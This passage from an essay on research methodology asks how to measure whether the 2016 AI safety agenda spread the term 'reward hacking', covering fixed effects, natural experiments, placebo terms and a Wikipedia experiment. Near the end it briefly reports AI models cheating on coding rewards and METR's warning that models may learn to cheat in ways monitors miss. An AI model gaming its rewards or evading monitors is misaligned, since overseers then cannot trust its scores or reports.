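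But fixed effects for the term and the person can't absorb how well a particular idea suits a particular person. Someone who trains models on rewards is closer to the researchers who wrote the 2016 agenda, and has more use for the term "reward hacking", than someone who studies image compression. Cheng and Weinberg acknowledge that their distance effect probably combines a causal effect with the fact that work becomes less relevant further from its origin.

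Their main question was whether scientists adopt women's ideas less often, and the design is stronger for answering it. Most ideas came from teams, so some potential adopters of an idea were closest in the network to a woman on the team and others to a man. At short distances, people whose nearest link was a woman adopted the idea less, and the gap was largest among men. Since the comparison is between people facing the same idea, its quality can't explain the difference. The researchers calculated that women's positions in the network explained 24 percent of the overall gap in adoption between women's and men's ideas, and lower adoption at the same distance explained the other 76 percent. These results are evidence that a term's spread depends partly on who introduced it. An abstract for *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, which also uses fixed effects, reports a similar dependence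 on age, with nearby researchers adopting young scientists' ideas most and distant ones preferring ideas from scientists in mid-career.

Cheng and Weinberg selected only ideas that were mentioned often in later work, so the results may not hold for an ordinary new phrase that hardly anyone repeats. Using the design in AI safety would also require a long list of terms, far more than three, because each author's constant can only be estimated from several terms that the author could have adopted.

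### Accidents and experiments

Better evidence comes from factors that change who sees something for reasons unrelated to their interests, such as the day of the week an email arrives. Invitees were less likely to respond to invitations sent on a weekend, so Wang and colleagues used the timing to isolate the part of exposure that they hadn't chosen. The effect was again positive, and more than ten times as large as in the simple comparison.

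They conclude that hidden differences between the groups had masked some of the effect. I'm less sure, because the method assumes that weekend timing affects citations only by changing who reads the invitation. If editors handle different kinds of papers or invite different people on weekends, the estimate is wrong. Even a small difference of this kind can cause a large error if weekend timing has little effect on who reads the invitation.

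*Serendipity in Science* (2023) describes another accident, a change in cataloguing rules that moved some journals to different library shelves. Between 1977 and 1983, scientists became more likely to cite journals near a moved journal's new position, especially the nearest ones. Nobody had moved the journals to suit a scientist's research, so this is good evidence that chance encounters affect what people cite.

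Conferences are weaker tests because people choose which ones to attend. *Comments are welcome* (2020) summarises research showing that mathematicians were more likely to cite people who attended the same conference, and more likely still if they were in the session where the cited paper was presented. But mathematicians go to sessions on subjects they care about, so they might have cited the paper anyway. The same review mentions that citations between Allied and Central Powers scientists fell when those from the Central Powers were banned from international conferences during and after the First World War. The banned scientists hadn't chosen to stay away, but the war may also have reduced citations in other ways.

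Researchers can also run an experiment instead of looking for a natural one. For *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley had doctoral students write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, then uploaded a randomly chosen half in January 2015 and held back the rest. They compared the wording of all 43 articles with that of chemistry papers from before and after the upload.

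Papers' similarity to the held-back articles fell by 0.08 percentage points because the language of chemistry keeps changing, while their similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.04 points. The effect of uploading is the difference between these changes, 0.12 points, which Thompson and Hanley translate into about one in every 830 meaningful words. A before-and-after comparison of the uploaded articles alone would have found only a third of this effect.

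They ran a second wave with 45 econometrics articles, but the chemistry articles got more than thirty times as many views, so they based their conclusions on chemistry alone. That choice is reasonable and they disclose it, but it means the result comes from one batch of articles in one science.

The experiment also shows why citations are a poor guide to this kind of influence. Scientists evidently took words from Wikipedia, but only 0.01 percent of scientific articles refer to a Wikipedia entry, according to research that Thompson and Hanley cite.

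### Placebo terms

Because researchers cannot randomize who read the 2016 agenda, they can check for bias by running the same comparison on a placebo term, one that the agenda did not promote. If the placebo term also appears to benefit from the agenda, that apparent benefit is a measure of the bias.

Shalizi and Thomas mention a version of this logic, which they credit to Elwert and Christakis. To learn how much Joey influences Ian, a researcher can find a third person who is as similar to Ian as Joey is but can't have influenced him. Any influence this third person seems to have comes from similarity alone, and any additional influence Joey seems to have is presumably real.

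In the example of the talk, the exposed authors' use of the term rose by 2 points more than the others' did. Suppose that the same calculation for a placebo term, which nobody mentioned in the talk, gives 1.5 points. The people who attended were evidently picking up the vocabulary of the subject faster anyway. Subtracting leaves

2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points

as the estimated effect of the talk, a quarter of the first estimate and a twelfth of the raw rise.

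The subtraction is valid only if, without the talk, the gap between the two groups would have widened by the same number of points for both terms. The talk must also have had no effect on the placebo term. When either condition fails, one can often tell in which direction the result is wrong:

| What goes wrong | The remaining 0.5 points are |
|---|---|
| The common cause widens the gap more for the real term than for the placebo term | Too high |
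| The common cause widens the gap more for the placebo term | Too low |
| The talk drew people into the subject, so they took up the placebo term as well | Too low |
| People who attended switched from the placebo term to the real one | Too high |

A good placebo for "reward hacking" is hard to find. "Scalable oversight" is unsuitable because the agenda promoted it too, and "specification gaming" is unsuitable because writers often choose between it and "reward hacking" in the same sentence. "Benchmark contamination", where a model saw the test answers during training, is more promising because it can also make scores misleading but wasn't one of the agenda's five problems. However, the cheating of 2025 gave people more reason to write about reward hacking than about contamination, so the remaining effect would probably be too high.

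It is therefore better to use ten placebo terms than one, and to choose them before looking at the results. Their starting frequencies should be similar to the real term's. If their estimates range from 0.2 to 2.4 points, an estimate of 2 points for the real term is unremarkable.

Detecting small effects also takes a lot of data. Suppose each of the four percentages in the example comes from a separate sample of 1,000 authors. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference of 2 points is then about 2.4 points either way, so even the first estimate could be due to chance. If the placebo term is as noisy as the real one, distinguishing the remaining 0.5 points from zero would take nearly 50,000 authors per sample. Following the same authors over time would reduce that number, but the audience at a talk would probably still be too small.

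Thompson and Hanley chose at random which articles to put online and which to hold back, so they did not need to argue that the two sets were comparable. This makes the held-back articles the best kind of placebo terms.

### From wording to research

Even a perfect experiment on wording only shows an effect on wording. Thompson and Hanley found that chemists' word choice moved towards Wikipedia's, which could happen without any change in the reactions they run. Similarly, a talk could persuade many people to write "reward hacking" instead of "overoptimization" without changing their research.

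To find an effect on research, one has to record what people did, using criteria that don't depend on the name:

| Outcome | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments run | A test of whether the proxy score rises while an independent measure of quality falls | Baldo and colleagues' check against a separate benchmark |
| Training practices changed | Developers close loopholes or alter the reward | Anthropic's changes to its training environments for Claude 4 |
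| Evaluations added | New tests that give a model the chance to cheat | Anthropic's coding tasks with no honest solution |

Searching for these outcomes using the phrase "reward hacking" would again only count words, and would miss OpenAI's audit of the rewards that favoured goblins.

The Claude 4 system card is unusually informative about research and engineering that went beyond a change of vocabulary. Anthropic increased its monitoring during training, trained human reviewers to spot reward hacks in its coding environments, and made its reward signal harder to exploit. It also built new evaluations and ran them throughout training as an early warning. But the card gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior as the reason for this work and doesn't mention a research agenda.

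Crediting the agenda would require showing that developers who knew it acted earlier or differently than developers who had seen the same cheating without knowing it. Their choice of remedy might reveal a difference. An obvious remedy is to penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, but METR warns that this may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and suggests repairing the scoring function instead. A company that repaired its scoring from the start may have been thinking about the general problem and not just about one embarrassing model. However, METR bases its warning on recent experiments, so a company could have learned this from them without knowing the agenda. A statistical comparison is hopeless because there are only a handful of such companies and they hire from one another. Interviews and internal documents would be more useful.

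None of the exposure studies described here covers an alignment term. They cover medicine, chemistry, mathematics and other established sciences, and most measure citations or words. Peer review may offer the closest thing to a ready-made design for AI safety, because conference organizers know which reviewers they asked to read the papers on goal misgeneralization in 2022. They could compare the experiments those reviewers ran afterwards with the experiments run by similar reviewers who were assigned other papers.

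A training programme for new researchers could run a randomised experiment. The organisers would list twenty little-known concepts, give each participant readings on a random ten, and check a year later which terms the participants used and which experiments they ran. For each concept, the organisers could then compare the participants who read about it with those who didn't. Because participants talk to each other, the experiment would underestimate the effect of the readings. It is also too late to test "reward hacking" this way, since few people who apply to such a programme today are likely to be unfamiliar with it.
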